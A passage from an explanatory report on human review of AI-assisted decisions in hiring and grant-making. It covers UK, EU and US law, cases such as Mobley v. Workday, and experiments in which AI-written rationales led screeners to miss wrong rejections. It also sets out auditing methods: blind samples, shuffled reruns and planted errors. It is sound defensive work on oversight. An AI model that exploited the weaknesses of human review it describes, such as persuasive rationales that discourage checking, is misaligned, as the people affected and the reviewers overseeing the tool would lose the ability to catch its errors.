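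The new UK law also allows more automation than the old one. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a change from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. An employer can now reject people below a set score before any recruiter has looked at them, as the ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) explains, provided it has a valid reason and the safeguards are in place. Part 5 of the Act, *Data protection and privacy*, lists four of them. The organisation has to:

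1. give the person information about the decision
2. let them make representations about it
3. let them obtain human intervention
4. let them contest it

Employers can therefore either involve a person properly in every decision or automate decisions with these safeguards. The employers in the ICO's report often did neither. They believed that a manager was deciding, so they hadn't put the required safeguards in place, although many had ordinary procedures for contesting a rejection. This mistake can leave a rejected candidate worse off than open automation would, because an employer that openly automates must at least tell candidates about the decision and let them challenge it.

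The details may still change. The ICO consulted on new guidance until 29 May 2026. It must also prepare a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which the law firm Burges Salmon, in *Automated decision-making* (2026), expected later in the year. Ministers can also make regulations that define what counts as meaningful involvement. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide for UK public bodies, notes that even if an organisation avoids these rules, other laws may still require human review, which should be "timely, meaningful, and competent".

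### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems themselves, with the strictest rules for uses it classes as high-risk. Those uses include filtering job applications, evaluating candidates and deciding whether people qualify for essential public benefits. The list doesn't mention research grants or supplier contracts, so a European version of the humanities or Veterans Affairs reviews might not count as high-risk.

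Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. But awareness may not help much, since Skitka's students knew that their flight computer could err and still followed many of its wrong instructions.

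Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them.

Neither article sets a minimum time per case or a share of errors that the overseers must catch. An employer could train its managers, give them an override button and still send each of them a thousand candidates a day. Such an employer would arguably fail to provide the required "necessary support", but no court has settled the point, because these duties don't apply yet. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

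### US hiring rules and lawsuits

The US has no general federal rule that a person must review an AI hiring decision. Ordinary discrimination law applies whether a person or a program rejects someone, and some states and cities have added their own rules. Since January 2026, for example, Illinois has required employers to tell people when they use AI in hiring and has prohibited uses that have a discriminatory effect. Two other sets of rules depend on what the human does.

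New York City requires employers to have certain hiring tools audited for bias every year and to notify candidates. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. The city's rules define this narrowly, as relying on the tool's score alone, giving it more weight than any other factor, or using it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. An employer that believes its managers treat the score as one factor among several can therefore decide it doesn't need an audit. Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), found only 18 published audits among 391 employers. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law and how many had decided it didn't apply to them.

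California's privacy regulator has adopted a stricter definition, and businesses already using such tools must comply with it from January 2027. A business avoids the rules on automated decisions only if the human decision-maker knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The manager in the ICO's red, amber and green case would fail the second requirement.

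The best-known lawsuit is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and every employer turned him down, in one case at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He argues that the software discriminates by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says its customers make the hiring decisions. In 2024 a federal judge allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, and in 2025 she let it proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

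A rejection at 1:50 a.m. suggests that no recruiter read the application, but it doesn't prove that AI ranked it, because a fixed filter could also have rejected it. To find out what happened, a court would need records of what the software did and which applications the employer's staff opened.

In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a federal claim that its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. Anyone could have found this simple rule by reading the settings. In January 2026 two applicants sued Eightfold, which scores candidates for employers. They argue that its scores are consumer reports, like credit reports, which would give applicants a right to see them and correct mistakes. If they win, applicants, who know their own careers better than any reviewer does, could do some of the checking that hiring managers skip.

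### Does requiring human review help?

Supporters of required review argue that people can correct some of a tool's mistakes. The best evidence comes from a child welfare office in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff used a risk-scoring tool to help decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault gave some cases the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it. Staff also had the caller's account and the family's records, so they weren't relying on the score alone.

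Review may also make it clear who is responsible. Centralia, a small city in Missouri, passed an ordinance in September 2026 that requires staff to verify anything they generate with AI, so they can't easily blame ChatGPT for errors. KBIA's *'An extra layer of protection'* (2026) reports that staff can lose their jobs if they use AI in ways their supervisors haven't authorised.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) makes the main case against relying on human approval. Green examined 41 policies and argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. Worse, in his view, the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty tools and avoid responsibility for them. He would require an agency to justify using a tool at all, and to show evidence that the planned oversight works, before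 adopting it.

Madeleine Clare Elish makes a related objection, using the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control, as a car's crumple zone absorbs a crash. An Ontario doctor who misses a referral invented by the software could be in this position. The doctor's name is on the notes, although the province approved the software after its own evaluators had found such errors.

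The two sides disagree partly about whether reviewers usually catch serious errors. If they did, Green's first argument would be much weaker. The Allegheny result doesn't settle whether they do, because staff there read the case details as a normal part of the job. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people could also have worked out the answer themselves, yet those who consulted the chatbot followed most of its wrong answers. Catching errors seems to depend more on having a reason to use the evidence than on having access to it.

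The supporters' argument about responsibility is weak because an organisation can be accountable for its tool's decisions whether or not anyone reviews them. In the humanities case, the court held the government responsible for the labels it adopted without needing to identify a careful reviewer. Naming a reviewer adds someone who can explain a particular decision, but only if that person looked at it.

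The ICO's findings are probably the best support for the worry about legitimacy. Employers pointed to their managers' involvement and so didn't provide the safeguards that automated decisions require. But these findings count against pretending to review, and the ICO still regards meaningful involvement as a safeguard when it covers every candidate. Lael Keiser, a professor of public affairs, told KBIA that people generally prefer AI systems in which humans dominate the decisions or at least take part. If so, even a token reviewer could make a poor tool more acceptable, so public opinion doesn't settle the matter either.

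Green seems right that an organisation shouldn't get credit for human review until it can show that the review catches errors. But removing the reviewer wouldn't necessarily help. A hiring manager who reads no rejected applications does nothing for those candidates, but removing the manager wouldn't help them either unless the employer used the time saved to handle appeals.

### What an approver needs

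The legal tests and the cases point to four things that an approver needs before their consent means much.

An approver needs evidence other than the output to check it against. A doctor can use their memory of the appointment, and a recruiter can use the CV. McDonald, the acting chairman of the humanities agency, would have needed the project descriptions or the applications to catch a rationale that was plausible but false.

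**Time** is the easiest of the four to calculate, although none of the legal tests above sets a minimum. A reviewer who has ten hours and needs three minutes per application can read 200. If the tool has ranked 10,000, the reviewer can read only 2% of them, and the organisation can't truthfully say that a person reviewed the rest.

Approvers need to know both the subject and what the tool can get wrong, and people who know one don't always know the other. Kingsland's council could judge whether the city wanted rules for data centres, but checking those rules against the zoning code may have required a planner or a lawyer.

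**Power to refuse.** An objection has to be able to change the outcome. DOGE overruled McDonald's objection. Ontario's evaluators found errors in every approved product, but the scoring system gave those errors little weight. The power to refuse also depends on how much effort refusing takes. If approval takes one click while a refusal needs a written justification and a supervisor's signature, a tired approver has a reason to agree.

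| Approver | Evidence | Time | Competence | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDonald, humanities grants | One-line rationales | Very little | Yes | No, in practice |
| Manager in the ICO's case study | Scores and full answers | Probably too little | Presumably | Yes |
| Doctor using an AI scribe | Was at the appointment | Unknown | Yes | Yes |
| Kingsland council | The text of the ordinance | Unclear | Needed specialist help | Yes |

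The four needs can't make up for one another. An expert who spots a wrongful rejection, for example, can't prevent it if others can overrule the objection. The earlier formula for catching an error therefore needs one more step:

P(error stopped) = P(caught) × P(objection takes effect, given caught)

If an approver catches 10% of errors and half of their objections succeed, they stop 5% of errors. Giving them full authority would raise this to 10%. Giving them the evidence and the time to use it could help far more, since the approver in this example misses 90% of errors.

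## Which checks catch errors before anyone acts?

Organisations can catch many AI errors before acting if they test the tool on cases they have already decided, then have people judge a random sample of new cases without seeing the AI's answers. The sample must include rejected cases, because checking only accepted ones can't reveal wrongful rejections. Reading the AI's written reasons can make reviewers less likely to catch its errors. In one experiment, screeners overruled about 80% of wrong rejections when they saw only the AI's recommendation, but about 40% when they also saw a rationale.

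### MIT Solve's audit

MIT Solve runs yearly competitions for projects that tackle social problems. With Harvard Business School and the University of Washington, it built a tool that estimates how likely each entry is to pass the first round. The tool sorts entries into "Pass", "Fail" and "To Review", and staff decide the "To Review" entries themselves.

MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* describes an audit of 80 entries that the AI tool had passed or failed. People agreed with the tool on 70. In eight of the ten disagreements, the tool had passed an entry that people would have failed, a mistake that later rounds can correct. In the other two, it had failed entries that people passed. After a second look, reviewers decided that the tool had been right about one. The other was wrongly rejected, although they didn't think it would have reached the semi-finals.

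The audit found one wrongful rejection, but MIT Solve doesn't say how many of the 80 entries the tool had rejected. If it was 40, the error rate among rejections was 2.5% in the sample and could plausibly be as high as 11% across all the tool's rejections. It is also unclear whether the people in the audit knew the tool's decisions, which might have made them more likely to agree.

The tool's reasons were less accurate than its decisions. In 53% of cases where both the tool and the reviewers failed an entry, the reviewers thought at least one of the tool's listed failure reasons was wrong. They considered 63% of its longer written rationales good enough to send to applicants, and MIT Solve has held off sending them. Reading the reasons is therefore a poor way to check this tool's decisions, since a wrong reason often came with a decision that the reviewers agreed with.

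People rejected 59% to 73% of the "To Review" entries, depending on the competition, and only 3% of these entries reached the semi-finals. MIT Solve suggests that it could let the tool reject more entries by itself. That would save staff time, but people passed the other 27% to 41% of these entries, so a stricter cut-off would need a new audit.

### What written reasons did to screeners

*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 72 experts and 156 community screeners judged 48 entries to MIT Solve's 2024 health competition. They worked alone, saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the entry, or saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

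Screeners with AI advice were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry than those without it. On subjective criteria, they followed the AI's recommendations to fail an entry 12 percentage points more often when those recommendations came with a rationale. On objective criteria, the rationale made no significant difference. Experts and non-experts were affected in much the same way.

Most worryingly, when GPT-4 recommended failing entries that a separate group of experts rated highly, screeners overrode it 80% of the time if it gave no rationale and 40% of the time if it gave one. Co-author Charles Ayoubi reports these figures in ESSEC Knowledge's *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox* but doesn't say how many such entries there were. The experiment had only 48 entries in total, so the figures may rest on a handful of them.

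*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a later paper on the same experiment, concludes that screeners made better decisions with AI recommendations than alone, whether or not they saw rationales, and that the rationales added nothing. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a newer version of that paper, which concludes that only the recommendations without rationales improved decisions. It argues that the rationales replaced "independent verification" with persuasive text.

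When the AI recommended failing an entry on objective criteria, screeners who clicked around more were more likely to overrule its recommendation. Looking harder may have led them to disagree, or they may have disagreed first and then looked for support.

### Stanford's tournament of proposals

Stanford Impact Labs, which funds research on social problems, gets more than 70 initial applications a year. Academics, practitioners and staff normally cut these to about 15 before subject experts take over. Its *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes an attempt to make this first cut with AI. Several AI agents wrote background analyses of each proposal, including a literature review. Another agent then made more than a thousand comparisons between pairs of proposals, and a method borrowed from chess turned the results into a ranking.

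The staff tested the system on more than 200 past applications. It was about as good as the human first-round reviewers at picking out proposals that the organisation eventually funded. In the 2025–26 round, staff ran it alongside their normal process and showed the AI reports to the main decision-makers before they settled the shortlist. The reports influenced some marginal decisions and included points that reviewers had missed.

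Past funding decisions are a convenient but flawed benchmark. A proposal normally had to pass first-round review to be funded, so if the reviewers had wrongly rejected a brilliant one, the test would count that rejection as correct. The AI may also have had an unfair advantage, because if its agents could search the web, they might have found pages about projects Stanford had already funded. The account doesn't mention any precaution against this.

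The AI would have shortlisted somewhat different projects than people did. Stanford Impact Labs says the difference might affect some fields or research methods more than others, and that it can't yet tell bias from better judgement. Subject experts could test this by assessing the proposals that only the AI chose and those that only people chose, without knowing which were which.

### The "la Caixa" Foundation's hidden trial

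The "la Caixa" Foundation, a large Spanish charity, receives 500 to 700 applications a year for its health research grants and funds about one in twenty. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) describes the foundation's tool for removing weak proposals before peer review. The tool uses three language models, smaller than those behind chatbots, trained on past proposals and their review scores. Each model sorts a proposal into a bottom, middle or top class, and the tool flags the proposal only if all three put it in the bottom class. Two experienced reviewers then look at each flagged proposal, and if either has a reasonable doubt, it goes to peer review as usual.

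In 2022 the foundation tested the tool without acting on its results. Every eligible proposal still went to peer review, so the foundation could see how the proposals the tool would have removed fared. The tool flagged 116 of 546 proposals, and reviewers who checked the flagged proposals kept 30. One of the remaining 86 won a grant, although two reviewers had independently agreed that it should be removed. It was unlike the projects that usually succeed, and the peer reviewers were divided on it.

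The reviewers also read 13 proposals that none of the models had flagged, and dismissed one that later won funding. They knew that all but a few of the proposals in the batch had been flagged, which may have lowered their opinion of the whole batch. They told the foundation that they found it hard to judge a proposal neutrally after learning that an algorithm had discarded it. The foundation chose to keep telling them, because otherwise they would have to review every proposal in full.

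After the trial, the foundation began using the tool in 2023. It flagged 98 of 493 proposals, and the reviewers reinstated 35 and confirmed the removal of 63. Those 63 never went to peer review, so nobody knows whether any of them deserved a grant. At the trial's rate of one in 86, the foundation would lose less than one fundable project a year, but that estimate rests on a single case, and the true rate could be around 5%. The foundation could monitor the rate by sending a few randomly chosen removals to peer review each year, without telling the peer reviewers which ones they are.

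### Seattle Worldcon's search for scandals

The 2025 World Science Fiction Convention in Seattle used ChatGPT to vet people whom its volunteers had already picked as panellists. The organisers told ChatGPT to "evaluate each person for scandals", such as racism, harassment or fraud, and to provide sources. File 770's *Seattle Worldcon 2025 Tells How ChatGPT Was Used in Panelist Selection Process* reprints their statement, including the prompt.

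According to the statement, volunteers opened the links ChatGPT returned, and the head of the programme, SunnyJim Morgan, also reviewed them before making each final decision. Fewer than five people lost their place because of something the search found, and the organisers hadn't yet told any of them.

The organisers checked the adverse findings, whereas the hiring managers in the UK regulator's report concentrated on the top candidates. Opening the links protects people from accusations that are invented or that concern somebody else with the same name. Mistaken identity was a real risk because the volunteers gave ChatGPT only people's names. But this check can't find scandals that ChatGPT missed, and the statement doesn't describe any review of people for whom ChatGPT returned nothing.

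The organisers apologised, mainly because they considered it wrong to use ChatGPT, a tool trained on writers' and artists' work. They promised that outside volunteers would repeat the vetting without AI. Comparing the two sets of findings would also show how much ChatGPT had missed.

### Testing the criterion on old cases

A funder can test a criterion before new applications arrive. Staff might choose 50 old cases, including clear acceptances, clear rejections and close calls. Two people who know the fund's purpose apply the written criterion to each case without looking up the original decision, then settle any disagreements about what the criterion means.

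The staff then run the tool on the same cases and count wrongful rejections separately from wrongful acceptances, because a tool can have high overall accuracy and still have a serious problem. If only 10% of applicants deserve funding, a tool that rejects everyone is 90% accurate.

If staff reword the prompt after seeing the errors, they need to test it again on different cases, because a prompt adjusted until it fits 50 cases may not fit the next 50. They should also look for both cases the tool wrongly flagged and cases it missed. The revised Veterans Affairs prompt had corrections only for contracts the tool had failed to flag.

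A test like this, on grants that agency staff had already rated, would probably have exposed the undefined "DEI" in the humanities prompt.

### Comparing facts with the record

A prompt can require the model to give a page number and the exact words behind each fact it extracts. Ordinary software can then search the application for those words. If they aren't there, a person looks at the case. The search catches invented quotations with almost no effort, but somebody still has to read a sample to check whether the genuine quotations support the extracted facts.

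Checking quoted passages doesn't work for claims that something is missing. There is no passage to quote for the claim that an applicant "names no partner clinic", so a person has to read the application, or at least search it for the word "clinic".

Staff should also search all the results for blank fields and for values that repeat in hundreds of rows, since the Veterans Affairs results contained both.

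### Rerunning in a shuffled order

The order in which applications are presented can change a model's ranking, so staff can have the model rank the same list several times in different random orders. Applications that stay on the same side of the cut-off every time have at least a consistent result. A person reviews any that cross it.

Suppose a funder has a model rank 1,000 applications for 100 grants three times, and 80 applications make the top 100 in every run while another 40 make it in one or two. Reading those 40 takes far less time than reading all 1,000, and they are the applications for which the model's ranking is least informative. But repeating the ranking can't reveal a mistake that the model makes in every run, so it can't replace checking a random sample of the rejections.

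### Scoring a blind sample

In a blind sample, people score randomly chosen cases by hand before they see the model's output. Someone other than the scorers should draw the sample and remove the AI's scores and comments. Choosing cases that look suspicious may find more errors, but it can't show how common errors are.

Finding no errors says less than people might expect. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n random cases are all correct is (1 − p)^n. For 60 cases, that chance is about 5% when p is about 5%. So after 60 cases without an error, the staff can be 95% confident only that the rate is no higher than about 5%. The general rule is

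highest plausible error rate ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is close to −3. To bring the limit down to 1%, the staff would need about 300 cases without an error.

The rule assumes that checkers find every error in the sample. If they find only 41%, as the managers in the BCG experiment did, the error rate could still be about 12% even if they find no errors in 60 cases.

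Whether a check catches errors also depends on which cases it samples. Suppose a funder uses a tool that rejects 900 of 1,000 applications, and 5% of the rejections are wrong. The funder loses 45 good applications, and checking the 100 accepted ones finds none of them. If all 100 accepted applications are good, the tool has rejected 45 of the 145 good ones, almost a third, even though 95% of its rejections were right.

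A random sample of 60 rejections would contain three of the 45 on average, and would have about a 95% chance of containing at least one. Even if the sample contained none, the funder might have turned away around 40 good applicants.

When the number of places is fixed, checking the accepted applications can give an indirect sign that better ones were rejected. If a funder accepts 100 applications but 45 of the rejected ones belong in the top 100, then 45 of the accepted ones do not, and a careful reader may notice that some are weak. The funder would still have to read rejected applications to find out which should replace them.

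Correcting only the errors found in the sample isn't enough, because three wrongful rejections among 60 suggest about 45 among 900. The staff also need to work out what the three have in common, search the other rejections for the same problem, and draw a new sample after fixing it.

### Planting errors to test the reviewers

An organisation can measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by planting errors in the material they check. Suppose it plants 20, and the reviewers find eight of them along with 12 real errors. Their detection rate is 8/20, or 40%. If they find real errors at the same rate, there were about 12/0.4 = 30 real errors, and about 18 remain.

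The estimate is rough because, with only 20 planted errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%, so there could be between 20 and 60 real errors. It is also too optimistic if the planted errors are easier to notice than the real ones. Reviewers who catch a misspelt name may still miss a wrongful rejection. A better test is to take an application that several experts agree is strong, mark it as rejected, and attach a plausible reason.

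Reviewers should know that the organisation sometimes plants errors, but not where they are. This gives them something to find even when the tool is usually right. That is also when motivating them costs the most, according to research described in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. The organisation has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove them all before anyone acts, or the test will cause wrongful rejections.

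### Do explanations and source links help?

MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI Explainability* reports that 77% of the experts on a panel the publication ran with BCG rejected the idea that good human oversight reduces the need for explanations. The experiments are few and less encouraging. Bug.hr's *Samo 0,7 % objašnjive AI testirano na ljudima* reports that researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory looked at 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found that only 126 included tests of their claims on people.

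Explanations can draw attention away from the evidence. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), people planning hospital shifts liked the explanations that came with AI advice, but the explanations didn't significantly change how much advice they accepted or how confident they were. Eye tracking showed that they looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were supposed to be judging.

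Warren (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, found a similar pattern in fact-checking. Participants judged claims with an AI's help and could easily open the underlying evidence. They used the evidence in every version of the experiment, but less often when the AI also gave a written explanation. They went back to it when the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed, so an explanation with noticeable flaws may do less harm than one that seems sound.

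Some people prefer not to see an AI's explanation. Alex Chan of Harvard Business School had participants act as loan officers and review real applications for $10,000 loans. They often chose not to learn why the AI considered one applicant riskier than another, even though the explanation might have revealed that race or gender played a part. They were more likely to skip the explanation when their bonus depended on repayment, according to Infobae's *Los empleados no están cuestionando lo suficiente los consejos de la IA* (2026).

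Other experiments are more favourable to explanations. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports that non-experts overruled 79% of an AI's wrong predictions with explanations and 66% without. With explanations, they also followed slightly more of its correct predictions (95% compared with 93%). In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025), one style of explanation seemed to reduce agreement with a low-accuracy AI, but no style changed people's confidence. The type of explanation probably matters a lot. One that directs people to something they can check should help more than a paragraph arguing that the AI is right.

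That would also explain why source links work better than explanations. In the research that Blanchard and colleagues review, people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources, whereas explanations alone made them rely more on both right and wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation can make the answer feel complete.

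### Warnings, uncertainty and deciding first

General warnings are easy to add but don't seem to help much. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes had no effect on how far medical students followed its diagnostic advice. Telling people where a particular system tends to fail looks more promising, and helped them catch errors in three kinds of task. A funder could use its own test results for this, for example by telling reviewers that the tool often overlooks partners named in attachments.

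A tool can also label each answer with a confidence level. These labels help only if the less confident answers are wrong more often, and whether that holds for a model's stated confidence depends heavily on the task. A funder could check by comparing the labels with the errors found in its blind sample. If the "very sure" answers are wrong as often as the "unsure" ones, reviewers should ignore the labels.

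People who have to decide before they see the AI's answer have their own view to compare it with, but they may still abandon that view when they should keep it. The executives in the Nvidia experiment wrote down a private forecast first, and those who then consulted ChatGPT still ended up less accurate.

In 2025, Jessica Bo and colleagues asked 400 people to answer logic questions or estimate quantities in pictures. Participants first answered alone, then saw a language model's advice and could change their answer. The advice came with a disclaimer, with its uncertain parts highlighted, or in a form that left people to work out the answer it implied. These measures reduced overreliance, but they generally didn't make people better at following the advice when it was right and rejecting it when it was wrong.

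A warning that makes people more suspicious of wrong advice probably also makes them more suspicious of right advice. Ibrahim and colleagues call the opposite of overreliance "underreliance". Suppose a model gives 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right, and a warning raises the share of wrong recommendations that people reject from 30% to 50% and the share of right ones they reject from 4% to 8%. People then catch 20 more errors but reject 36 more correct recommendations. The warning has made things worse unless the errors caught are much more serious than the rejections of correct advice. An organisation that tests a safeguard therefore has to count both the errors people catch and the correct recommendations they reject.

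### When human overrides make results worse

For yes-or-no decisions where every mistake costs the same, overrides improve the results if

e × h > (1 − e) × f

Human review reduces the total number of errors only if reviewers correct more of the AI's errors than they introduce by overturning its correct decisions. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time and reviewers correct 60% of its errors, review helps as long as they overturn fewer than 15% of its correct decisions. If the AI is wrong only 2% of the time and reviewers still correct 60% of its errors, that limit falls to about 1.2%.

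In the BCG experiment, 70% of the passages that managers flagged contained errors, but the documents were full of planted errors. With fewer errors, a larger share of the flags would have been false alarms.

In one forecasting contest, combining human and AI forecasts gave worse results than using the AI alone. Felipe Csaszar and colleagues asked AI models and 346 experienced managers which of 30 new Kickstarter projects would raise more money. The projects started after the models' training ended, so the models couldn't have memorised the results. According to Tech Times' *AI Predicts Startup Success Better Than Expert Panels* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro put nearly four in five pairs of projects in the right order, while the best human forecasters managed about three in five.

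This study combined forecasts and didn't test what happens when people overrule the AI for a specific reason. It also measured how much money each project raised, which isn't the same as merit. Overrides should work better when reviewers have information the tool lacks, as child welfare staff in Allegheny County did when a fault gave families the wrong risk score.

An organisation can also limit the harm a bad override does. At the "la Caixa" Foundation, a reviewer who overrules the tool only sends a proposal on to peer review. None of the 65 proposals that reviewers rescued in the two rounds won a grant, but each unnecessary rescue took no more work than an ordinary review. Letting reviewers reject proposals that the tool had kept would be riskier, since a mistake could end an applicant's chances.

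### What the checks cost

The table gives a rough budget for a funder with 1,000 applications. It assumes that a person needs 20 minutes to judge one application and five minutes to check the facts extracted from it against the original.

| Check | Work involved | Staff time | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the criterion | Two people judge 50 old cases | 33 hours | Problems that the old cases don't contain |
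| Compare facts | One person checks 100 applications | 8 hours | Bad judgements based on correct facts |
| Shuffle and rerun | One person reads 40 applications that cross the cut-off | 13 hours | Errors that the model repeats in every run |
| Score a blind sample | One person judges 60 rejections | 20 hours | Error rates below about 5% |
| Plant errors | One person prepares 20, at 15 minutes each | 5 hours | Weaknesses that the planted errors don't test |

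Together these take about 80 hours, roughly a quarter of the 333 hours needed to read every application once. Running the model several more times probably adds little to the cost. Stanford Impact Labs spent about $200 to analyse and rank its whole pool, compared with about $3,000 for its usual first round. But it still plans to have people review every proposal, so the $200 is so far mostly an extra cost.

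A light human check can also use up much of the time a tool saves. In 2023 the "la Caixa" Foundation had two reviewers look at each of 98 flagged proposals to spare its peer reviewers 63 of them. Many reviewers from the 2022 trial doubted that this was worthwhile, and some suggested a lottery among the proposals that passed the first screening. The foundation replied that a quick look takes much less effort than a full review, and that about 30% of the proposals reaching peer review were still too weak for a lottery to be safe.

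If the funder can run only one check on the new applications, the blind sample of rejections is probably the best choice. It needs no special software, and it covers applications that nobody would otherwise have read. The staff have to finish it before the letters go out, early enough to rerun the tool or read the rejected applications themselves if the sample turns up too many errors.
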